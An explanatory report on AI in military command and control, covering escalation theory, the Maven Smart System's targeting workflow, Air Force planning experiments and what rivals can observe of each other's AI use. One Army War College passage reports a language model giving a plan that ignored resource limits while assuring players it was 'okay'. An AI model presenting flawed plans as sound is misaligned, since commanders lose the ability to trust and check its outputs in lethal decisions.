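# Military AI in command and control, and the risks of not knowing a rival's capabilities

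## What command and control is, and what stability and escalation mean

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct armed forces. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, by the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, starts from the US military's official definition: a commander's exercise of authority over the forces assigned to a mission, through staff, equipment, communications, facilities and set procedures. Control can be narrower than command. In a glossary by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, control may cover only part of what a subordinate unit does. A commander can therefore let software control one activity, such as steering a radar, and keep command of everything else.

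Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into command and control because commanders never know as much as they want about where an enemy is and what it intends. Software that sifts more data in less time should reduce that uncertainty. But a rival cannot easily tell how good the software is, how widely the force uses it, or which decisions commanders leave to it. Using AI to reduce one side's uncertainty therefore increases the other's. Does that make crises and wars more dangerous, and if so, what could rivals do about it?

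### From a radar contact to an order

In a hypothetical example of command and control, a coastal radar detects an aircraft 90 kilometres from a naval base. It is flying towards the base at 300 metres per second and will arrive in five minutes. The radar measures the aircraft's position, height and speed, and a data link sends these measurements to an operations centre inland. Software there compares the track with other evidence and finds that no airline has filed a flight plan for that route, the aircraft is not broadcasting its identity, and its radar signature resembles that of a strike aircraft that the neighbouring state flies. By the time a watch officer has read the result and called the commander, two of the five minutes have passed.

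The commander's staff give her several possible plans, which officers call courses of action. She can radio a warning and wait, send two fighters already in the air to take a look, or let a missile battery fire if the aircraft crosses a certain line. She sends the fighters and tells the battery to stand ready. Her order goes out over the same links that brought the report in. The aircraft turns away, the radar detects the turn, and the staff start again with the updated information.

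None of this requires AI, but AI could be used at almost every step, including labelling the contact, ranking the courses of action and choosing which fighters to send. Shanahan expects it to help most before the decision, by giving people a fuller understanding of the situation, but he thinks AI in C2 is worth having only if results are significantly better than without it. A wrong label looks much like a right one to the commander, and with three minutes left she may accept it even where other evidence should make her doubt it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

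### The five layers of a battle network

The chain from radar to fighters is a small battle network. A battle network is the set of linked layers a modern force uses to sense, communicate, process information, decide and strike. Such networks are older than computers. Shanahan recounts a 2016 speech in which Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, credited Britain's victory in the Battle of Britain partly to three connected grids (sensors, command and communications, and fighters) that let the British mass their aircraft at the right place and time.

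Todd Harrison, then a defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, uses a finer division in CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* (2021):

- The sensor layer collects data on where forces are, whose they are, and whether an attack hit its target. A radar emits energy and can give away its own position. An infrared camera only receives, so an enemy has more trouble finding it.
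- The communications layer carries data and orders among the other layers. Enemies can jam or intercept many of its links, and distance adds delay: a signal needs about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite in geostationary orbit and return.
- The processing layer turns raw data into something a person can use, such as a radar echo into a probable aircraft type. It can run on the sensor itself, close to the fighting, or in a distant data centre, which offers far more computing power but depends on a long link that may fail in war.
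- The decision layer is where somebody, or something, chooses what to do.
- The effects layer acts on the enemy. Besides missiles and bombs it includes jamming and cyberattack, whose results third parties may never see.

One machine can belong to several layers. An airborne early-warning aircraft, for example, carries both a radar and the computers and crew that interpret what it detects.

Machines have long had a part in the decision layer. Harrison points out that the human eye can pick out objects only within about two miles, so a fighter pilot who engages at longer range already relies on electronic sensors and a computer's classification of the target as friend or foe. The pilot can fire on that classification alone. In the last-ditch defence of a ship against incoming missiles, a human may be too slow to take part.

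### Software that advises, weapons that select

A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a human. The software in the naval base example is one, and so is the US military's Maven Smart System.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition is in the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could override it. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024),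 written for members of the US Congress, gives the example of certain guided missiles that find their own way to a target after launch.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the US categories of weapon autonomy depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and that no agreed definition exists in international forums. A system's sophistication matters little, so an old ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles can count as autonomous while a far more advanced planning model does not. The same hardware can also change category when its owner changes a setting or a rule, which an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

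CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for a wider definition of a weapon system, under which the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. The argument has some merit, because if software has chosen the target and the moment, a person who merely approves may add very little. But the wider definition could also take in much of the software in a modern headquarters, and a rule written for drones would then have to fit staff work.

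The US military is also changing how it describes the human role in targeting. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revised targeting doctrine contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. Those future systems would presumably act unless a person intervened in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Directive 3000.09 may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it, and Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary, concerned that a rapid revision could curtail human judgement over the use of force.

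### A good model and a well-integrated one

Integration means how deeply a force has built AI into its data, networks, procedures and delegated authority. People who discuss military AI often confuse integration with how good the AI model is.

Suppose one navy has an excellent model that runs on a separate computer, so officers have to type reports into it and read its answers aloud. A second navy has a mediocre model that receives every radar track within a second, sends its suggestions straight to the ships, and has standing permission to move sensors. In the five-minute case above, the second navy is probably better off, even though the first navy's model would do better in tests.

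Ordinary military hardware has the same problem. Harrison observed in 2021 that the F-22 and the F-35, the US Air Force's two most advanced fighters, could not communicate directly with each other, so the military was flying U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with a special payload to relay between them. The second part of CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force* goes further, claiming that gains in speed, range and accuracy grow more than proportionally as a force connects more sensors, platforms and communication paths. CSIS illustrates this with hypothetical scenarios, so it is better treated as a plausible rule of thumb than as a measured relationship. If it is even roughly right, a rival cannot tell much about what a force can do from knowing only which model it has bought.

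### Escalation and its three kinds

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles in the conflict as a major escalation.

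The RAND study describes escalation as a steep slope with the worst outcome at the bottom. It rejects the ladder that strategists often picture because people climb ladders deliberately, whereas states sometimes stumble into larger wars. The study distinguishes three ways of reaching the bottom.

Escalation is deliberate when a state chooses it. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy, despite the danger that this would anger neutral states and lead them to side with Britain.

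Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on its rival. In late 1950, after expelling the North Korean army from the south, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. Officials considered the possibility that China might intervene and dismissed it. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would fight, but they did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China's entry led to two more years of war. Even with hindsight, scholars had trouble identifying what had provoked Beijing. Historians long assumed it was the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south.

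Accidental escalation comes from error or malfunction. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force retaliated by raiding Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities.

Suppose the commander at the naval base had fired. If she did it to show resolve, the escalation was deliberate. If she thought shooting down an intruder was routine but the neighbour regarded it as an act of war, the escalation was inadvertent. If the software had mislabelled a lost airliner, it was accidental. The neighbour would see the same missile launch in all three cases and would have to guess which kind of escalation it was.

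The guess matters because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a deliberate act, but not a misunderstanding or an accident. Misunderstandings call for clearer thresholds, and accidents call for training, reliable equipment and firm rules. Governments also use confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information or rules of conduct, to prevent unintended conflict. The RAND study warns that these can backfire, since a state that shows how anxious it is to avoid escalation may encourage a bolder opponent to escalate deliberately.

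### Stability between nuclear-armed rivals

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies, similarly describes it as mutual deterrence without any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Strategic stability does not guarantee peace, because two states that both expect nuclear war to be ruinous may feel freer to fight below the nuclear level. Theorists call this the stability-instability paradox.

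Stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state with this capability can wait when a warning looks doubtful, but a state without it faces what strategists call use-or-lose pressure, because an attack could destroy its weapons before it fires them.

Besides surviving missiles, this requires leaders to learn that an attack has happened, decide what to do, and get an order through. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of warning sensors, procedures and links that lets them do so. It is a battle network like the one at the naval base, with far higher stakes. Trinkunas and Lin point out that a cyberattack could, at least in principle, cut nuclear forces off from the leaders who command them without destroying any warheads. They argue that AI may help leaders pick real signals out of the noise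 through better analysis, but may also lead them to misread a crisis by speeding up events and giving faulty advice.

### The security dilemma

States can also make each other less safe when there is no crisis and none of them wants one. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* describes this pattern among nuclear-armed states, where new weapons programmes raise tension and a step meant to counter one rival can alarm a third country.

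Officers in the neighbouring country have heard that the naval base has new software. They do not know whether it only labels contacts or can also release missiles, or whether the commander could overrule it in time. Not knowing what a rival's systems can do or how the rival uses them is called capability uncertainty. If the officers prepare for automatic missile release because it is the most dangerous possibility, rather than the most likely one, they are doing worst-case planning. They might order their pilots to keep well away from the coast, or to jam the radar at the first sign of trouble. The commander at the base could easily take the jamming for the start of an attack.

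## How AI is used in command and control, step by step

The officers in the neighbouring country cannot find out what the naval base's software does. More is publicly known about one real system, the US military's Maven Smart System, because officials and contractors have demonstrated it on video. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to label objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system in detail. The wider Maven programme also builds image-recognition models, and the Smart System uses their output as one of its many data sources.

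### One target, from sensor to damage report

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher parks beside a warehouse during a war. A drone films it, a radar satellite passes overhead, and a listening station picks up a radio transmission from somewhere close by.

Maven first has to take in this data. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from separate terminals, because many sensors store data in formats that other systems cannot easily read. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, recalled spending 97 per cent of the time getting the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software now does most of the collecting, and people decide which feeds to connect.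 If a feed stops or falls behind, the map may still show the truck at the warehouse an hour after it has left.

The next step is detection. Computer-vision models search the drone video and draw a yellow box around anything they recognise as a potential target. People could not review all the imagery themselves. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. An analyst then confirms or rejects each detection. A careful analyst can catch the error if the model has mistaken a fuel tanker for a launcher, but a launcher that the model has missed is harder to catch because no box marks it.

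In tests before the Iran war, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. Newer models may well be better. Changes in the weather can also make an algorithm less accurate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes soldiers who noticed this happening and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm.

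Maven then puts the video detection, the radar image and the radio transmission on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces. Each user sees only what their role and clearance allow, so two officers may see different things in the same area. An analyst has to judge whether the three reports concern the same truck, since the transmission might have come from inside the warehouse. Two reports based on the same drone video can also look like independent confirmation.

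The analyst moves the detection into the targeting workflow with a few clicks. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking reflects only what is in the data. For example, the fastest option might be an aircraft whose bombs are too big to use near houses, but the algorithm won't rank it lower for that if nobody has recorded that people live near the target.

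Maven also carries the request up the chain of command for approval. Someone with the authority has to decide whether the truck is a lawful target and worth attacking. By then the commander is probably looking at a picture, a label, a location and a suggested weapon, and may not know how unsure the analyst was about the label.

How much people do after approving a target depends on how their unit sets up the software. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks the weapon and orders the strike. But Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026 that a more automated arrangement is possible. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes this arrangement, in which a human approves the target and the software then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed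 them on with a phone or tablet.

The order goes out from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from identifying a target to acting on it used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Removing those handovers leaves the truck less time to drive off, but it also removes chances for someone to notice that the truck is actually a fuel tanker.

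After the strike, analysts use the drone's video to assess the damage and record their findings in Maven. Smoke may hide the result. Analysts may also miss an earlier labeling error and record a burnt-out fuel tanker as a destroyed launcher.

### How a language model drafts a course of action

Maven later gained language models, which Palantir supplies through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. This software layer lets users ask questions about uploaded documents or set up assistants with access to their unit's own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has said that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield in ordinary English,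 receiving several proposed plans and then proceeding with parts of one in the same window. The demonstration illustrated features that were still planned at the time, but CSIS considers it consistent with Batir's description.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four parts: analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them, and choosing one. A language model can most obviously help with developing courses of action. The staff give it the commander's intent, a list of available forces, data on their weapons and an estimate of what the enemy will do, and tell it to rely on those documents. The model then writes a plan for which unit goes where, when and with what support. It generates the plan piece by piece, each piece being a likely continuation of the text so far. The staff can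 ask for a more cautious version and get it in seconds.

This procedure does not guarantee that the aircraft have enough fuel. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that language models in experiments at the US Army War College could not reliably calculate, truly reason about geography, or dependably remember anything beyond the text they can hold at once. A sensible design would therefore leave distances, fuel and timing to conventional software and use the language model to propose and explain.

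The staff still have to check that the forces in each draft exist, can arrive in time and have the right weapons, and that the plan does what the commander wants. Then they wargame it, usually with somebody playing the enemy and looking for the most damaging reply. Quantities are easier to check than morale or an opponent's will to fight. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, fears that AI will push planners further towards whatever they can measure. He compares this with the US military's use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam, where units exaggerated the figures and even accurate ones would have been poor evidence of the enemy's determination.

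### What trials found about speed and quality

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built planning tools in short sprints, and the Air Force compared the tools' plans with those of military staff. The experiments tested AI planning tools in general, so the results do not measure language models alone.

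The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. In the second, staff using traditional methods wrote three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan. But a general on the project told reporters that not all the AI plans were viable (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He partly blamed the schedule, since the developers had only two weeks.

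The 400-fold figure also leaves out the time needed to check the plans. An officer who spent two minutes on each of the ten would need 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three. Commanders might still prefer ten options to three, but with checking included, the speed gain would be far smaller than 400-fold.

The third experiment took place in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that only 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97 per cent, and the AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster than people. The organisers observed no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up).

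Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but the organisers deliberately included some problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. Participants worked under time pressure after reading about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and often forgot or misremembered it. The software did not have this problem, but the company behind the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and written passage into a form its algorithm could use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

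The comparison is also uneven because the Air Force set its best tool against the overall result for humans. Henley gives no success rate for the other tools. One lieutenant who took part described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. This made the third experiment a poor test of the sort of error that had appeared in the second. DASH is good evidence that software can draft plans very quickly from prepared data, but much weaker evidence that the plans would be better than those of an experienced staff working on a familiar problem.

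The Army's evidence is less formal and less encouraging. On 18 July 2025, a team in a wargame at the Army War College used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had at first discouraged the team from using AI because of earlier experience. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them deferred to Donovan because it had "said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

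An exercise earlier that month exposed a different weakness. Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario, the students' papers, nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, so nobody considered how the crisis might affect the island. The students' final policy was, however, much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from two events with a model that is now old. A better model might well have mentioned Taiwan, but it could also make staff less likely to look for what is missing if they ask for a draft before thinking about the problem.

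### Twenty people, 2,000 people and 1,000 decisions an hour

Two common claims about Maven are easy to misread: that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, and that the system can handle 1,000 targets an hour. Both appear in Probasco's August 2024 study.

The first claim compares two targeting cells, the groups of staff who choose targets and assign weapons to them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cell for urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched its performance with roughly 20 people. The corps did this in exercises, which began with simple simulations and worked up to live fire at practice targets. She does not say whether "performance" meant speed, number of targets or accuracy, and she deliberately left out details of a system still in operational use. The figure of 20 presumably excludes the developers, who came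 from at least 21 companies.

In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the NGA, went a little further, saying that the 20 had matched and even exceeded the 2003 performance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). A large reduction in staff is easy to believe, since software now does much of the searching and copying. The hundredfold figure is less convincing because it compares an exercise with a war.

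The figure of 1,000 an hour began as an Army goal. Probasco wrote that Army leaders wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, where a decision could mean choosing a target or dismissing one. Whitworth likewise called it a "vision" that the Army was trying to meet. By the time of the Iran war, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presented it as something Maven could already do, and counted targets nominated for strikes instead of decisions. A unit that dismissed 950 detections and attacked 50 in an hour would meet the Army's goal but fall far short of Sandboxx's figure.

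The goal is already demanding. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions equally over an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it is very little time to find out who is inside a building.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, was the first large test of Maven for which officials have published figures. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, according to CSIS. Defense Department officials reported more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At a September 2026 conference, Stanley gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day and 14 an hour (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

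It is unclear how much of this is due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before the system existed, but does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, and on how many targets planners had chosen before the war. Targeting a fixed air base that analysts have watched for years requires much less help from AI than targeting a truck that arrived this morning. Officials have said that Maven helped to strike these targets, which could mean anything from finding a launcher to showing a known bunker on a map.

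The totals also leave out how many labels were wrong, how many recommendations people rejected and how many civilians died, so they cannot show whether the speed reduced accuracy. Even for a single mistaken strike, investigators would have to establish at which step the error arose. An image model might have mislabelled a building, somebody might have relied on an old record of its use, or a commander might have had correct information and judged it badly. Only the first would be a fault in the image model. Investigators would need a record of what the software displayed, who approved it and how long they looked.

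### How far Maven has spread

In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA Maven, his agency's imagery tool, had 20,000 active users. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. The two officials may not have been counting the same product, although their figures roughly fit Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. The figures show that Maven is widely used, but they don't measure how much anyone depends on it, because a clerk who opens the map once a week counts the same as an officer who uses it to approve strikes.

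The military has struggled to supply enough computing power. Whitworth warned in Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024) that detections and models had multiplied while computing power had stayed at its 2017 level, and that the system was starting to slow down. In September 2026, Mazol still called computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, partly because the military cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

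Maven's funding is also becoming more secure. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. In his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, he promised stable funding and integration across the department. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, were already using Maven when he gave the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

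Feinberg's larger aim is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, the Pentagon's long-standing plan to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of every US service and of close allies. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its fiscal year 2027 budget to help achieve this. The plan may face bigger obstacles than money. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. It also criticised restrictive data rules and duplicated work between the services.

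The Marine Corps shows how quickly access to Maven can widen once a service has paid for it. Until autumn 2026, the Corps' licence covered only certain commands and a single secret-level network. Since 1 October, Marine units at every level, including the reserves, can give their people accounts on any network the unit has permission to use. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) cites a source who said that this covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and the Corps had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

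Much of the newer use has little to do with targeting. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that Stanley has described work on supply chains, force readiness and budgeting. This makes the system harder to classify, because a unit with Maven may be using it to find missile launchers or to order spare parts.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the headquarters that commands allied operations, and announced in June 2026 that the system was fully ready technically and operationally. Some members, including Germany and France, have not adopted Maven in their national forces. The head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out a purchase in April because he found it unthinkable to give a private company's staff access to a national military database. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report based on Reuters, quotes a Palantir executive who denied that the company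 or the US government could switch the system off remotely.

European governments have a recent reason to worry about depending on American suppliers. Ukraine said terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. American and Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, disagreed about what had happened. Ukraine and Israel have used AI-assisted targeting in their recent wars, so, at least for Ukraine, an outside supplier's reliability can affect the fighting.

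### Which language models the US military uses, and on what terms

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified US networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. According to CSIS, Maven's language tools ran on Claude from then until at least spring 2026. The press has reported that US forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war.

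By then the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over terms. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and dropped restrictions the Pentagon had previously accepted on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. They disagreed about whether a supplier may limit the military's use of a model beyond what the law requires. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliged Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in their Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

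Anthropic went to court over the supply-chain designation, and on 30 August 2026 *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reported that a federal judge had permanently blocked it as illegal and without basis. The report appeared in a minor outlet, and an appeal could change the outcome. The ruling would not by itself force the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

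SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. When CSIS described these deals, it was unclear which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven. The Pentagon has a separate portal, GenAI.mil, for more general work. The portal offered Google's Gemini and had added tools from OpenAI and xAI by September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

The military cannot replace a model inside Maven just by buying a new one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he could not simply switch on other models because connecting them to classified systems is a lot of work. He also said the department would never again depend on a single supplier. Palantir says its software works with many different models. If so, the military could change the model behind Maven while the screens, procedures and users stayed much the same, and a rival who had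 identified the old model would have to start again.

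## What rivals can and cannot learn about each other's AI integration

Missiles are easier for intelligence officers to track than software like Maven. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress on the subject, lists China's missile types with their ranges, charts its growing missile silo fields and counts its surveillance satellites. On military AI, it names the uses China is investing in, such as intelligence analysis and help with decisions, but doesn't estimate how many Chinese headquarters have such software or how many decisions the software influences.

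Military hardware can also be hard to count. The officials write that China had more than 359 intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance satellites in January 2024 and launched 67 that year, yet they put the new total at over 500. Presumably the two totals use different definitions. But a satellite is at least a distinct object that other countries can watch. Silos take a long time to build and stay in one place, and foreign radars are likely to track missile flight tests.

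Integration is much harder to observe. A force can copy a program to a thousand headquarters without moving anything that a satellite could photograph, and can change what the program is allowed to do by altering a setting. Rivals would learn little even from a reliable count of copies, because some users would depend on the program and others would hardly open it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They add that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and frequently wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

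### What outsiders can learn about each component

Outsiders can often find out which AI models a military has bought. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok models to its GenAI.mil portal and specified the security level of the data they would handle, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Some Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so American analysts can test them. But testing the public version reveals little about a copy that an army has retrained on secret data and connected to its radars.

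Computing power leaves physical traces, because large data centres need heavy power and cooling equipment and their owners have to obtain chips. The Department of Defense judged that through 2024 China was behind the West in the most advanced graphics processors with possible military uses. Smuggling makes the gap harder to measure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the same Pentagon document, reported that illicit networks had likely helped companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei obtain American chips for projects of potential military significance. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a shopping assistant or a model that recognises warships.

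Outsiders can count many of a rival's sensors but can't easily see whether anyone combines the data they collect. Procurement notices help, because an army that wants software to merge radar and satellite data may have to describe the job to suppliers. But such a notice could mean that the army lacks the capability, that it wants a better version of what it has, or that one research institute just wants to experiment.

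Rivals can also see parts of each other's networks. The Department of Defense describes military fibre-optic cables running across mainland China and out to its artificial islands in the South China Sea. A rival can infer from a cable that two headquarters could exchange data, but not that either one's software can read what the other sends. Similarly, a photograph of an F-22 parked beside an F-35 would not have revealed that the two aircraft were unable to communicate directly.

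Exercises reveal something about training. In October 2024, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) held a one-day exercise around Taiwan, Joint Sword-2024B. The US Department of Defense counted 14 navy ships, 12 coast guard ships and about 153 aircraft that entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, and it thought one aim was to test joint command and control. Observers can time how fast ships and aircraft respond to each other, but they would struggle to tell whether software coordinated the movements or staff officers had rehearsed them for weeks. The PLA also knows that others are watching. According to US officials quoted by DefenseScoop, China combined official accounts with fake Taiwanese ones during its 2024 exercises to exaggerate the PLA's capabilities.

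Official writing is the best guide to doctrine, but it can be years out of date. The PLA issued its current outline for joint operations in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The previous generation of doctrine dated from 1999, and PLA leaders have complained that they cannot update doctrine on a rolling basis. China does not publish its top-level strategic guidelines.

Delegated authority is probably the hardest component to observe, because it depends on rules and settings that a commander can change in minutes and that may differ between peace and war. A force's structure gives some hints. In the PLA, political commissars from the Communist Party have equal standing with commanders. The China analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this may hinder rapid decisions with AI, and he called the PLA's implementation of AI "spotty". But leaders who distrust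 their officers might prefer to hand more decisions to centrally controlled software, so the commissar system could be a sign of either more or less delegation to AI.

Spies could in principle learn the most, by copying the AI's actual permissions from a headquarters computer. In late 2024 US authorities charged two serving soldiers with conspiring to pass defence information to people in China, including secret and top secret hard drives and information on US readiness for a conflict with China. But a list of permissions copied in March could be out of date by May. A state that has stolen such a list will also try to hide the theft, so its rival can't be sure what that state knows.

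Combat tests several components at once. A missile battery that fires a second after detecting an aircraft has probably not waited for a human decision. If it fires after 30 seconds, someone may have studied the evidence or simply approved the launch out of habit. Outsiders also have trouble seeing what passes between networks. In May 2025, Pakistan reportedly used advanced Chinese-made weapons against India. Indian military officials later said that Pakistan may have received real-time satellite imagery or other intelligence from Beijing, which China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor overtly denied. These details come from a US congressional commission, as summarised in IANS's *US report flags China's military assistance to Pakistan during Operation Sindoor* (2026). A year after the fighting, an engineer from a Chinese aircraft maker confirmed on state television that he and colleagues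 had given technical support on site, but it was still unclear whether Pakistan had received any imagery.

### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a progression from mechanisation (better machinery) through informatisation (networks and data) to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other emerging technologies. The Department of Defense says China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing. China's public goal for 2027 is to accelerate all three processes together. In 2024, however, the PLA was experimenting with different AI systems and still working out the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare.

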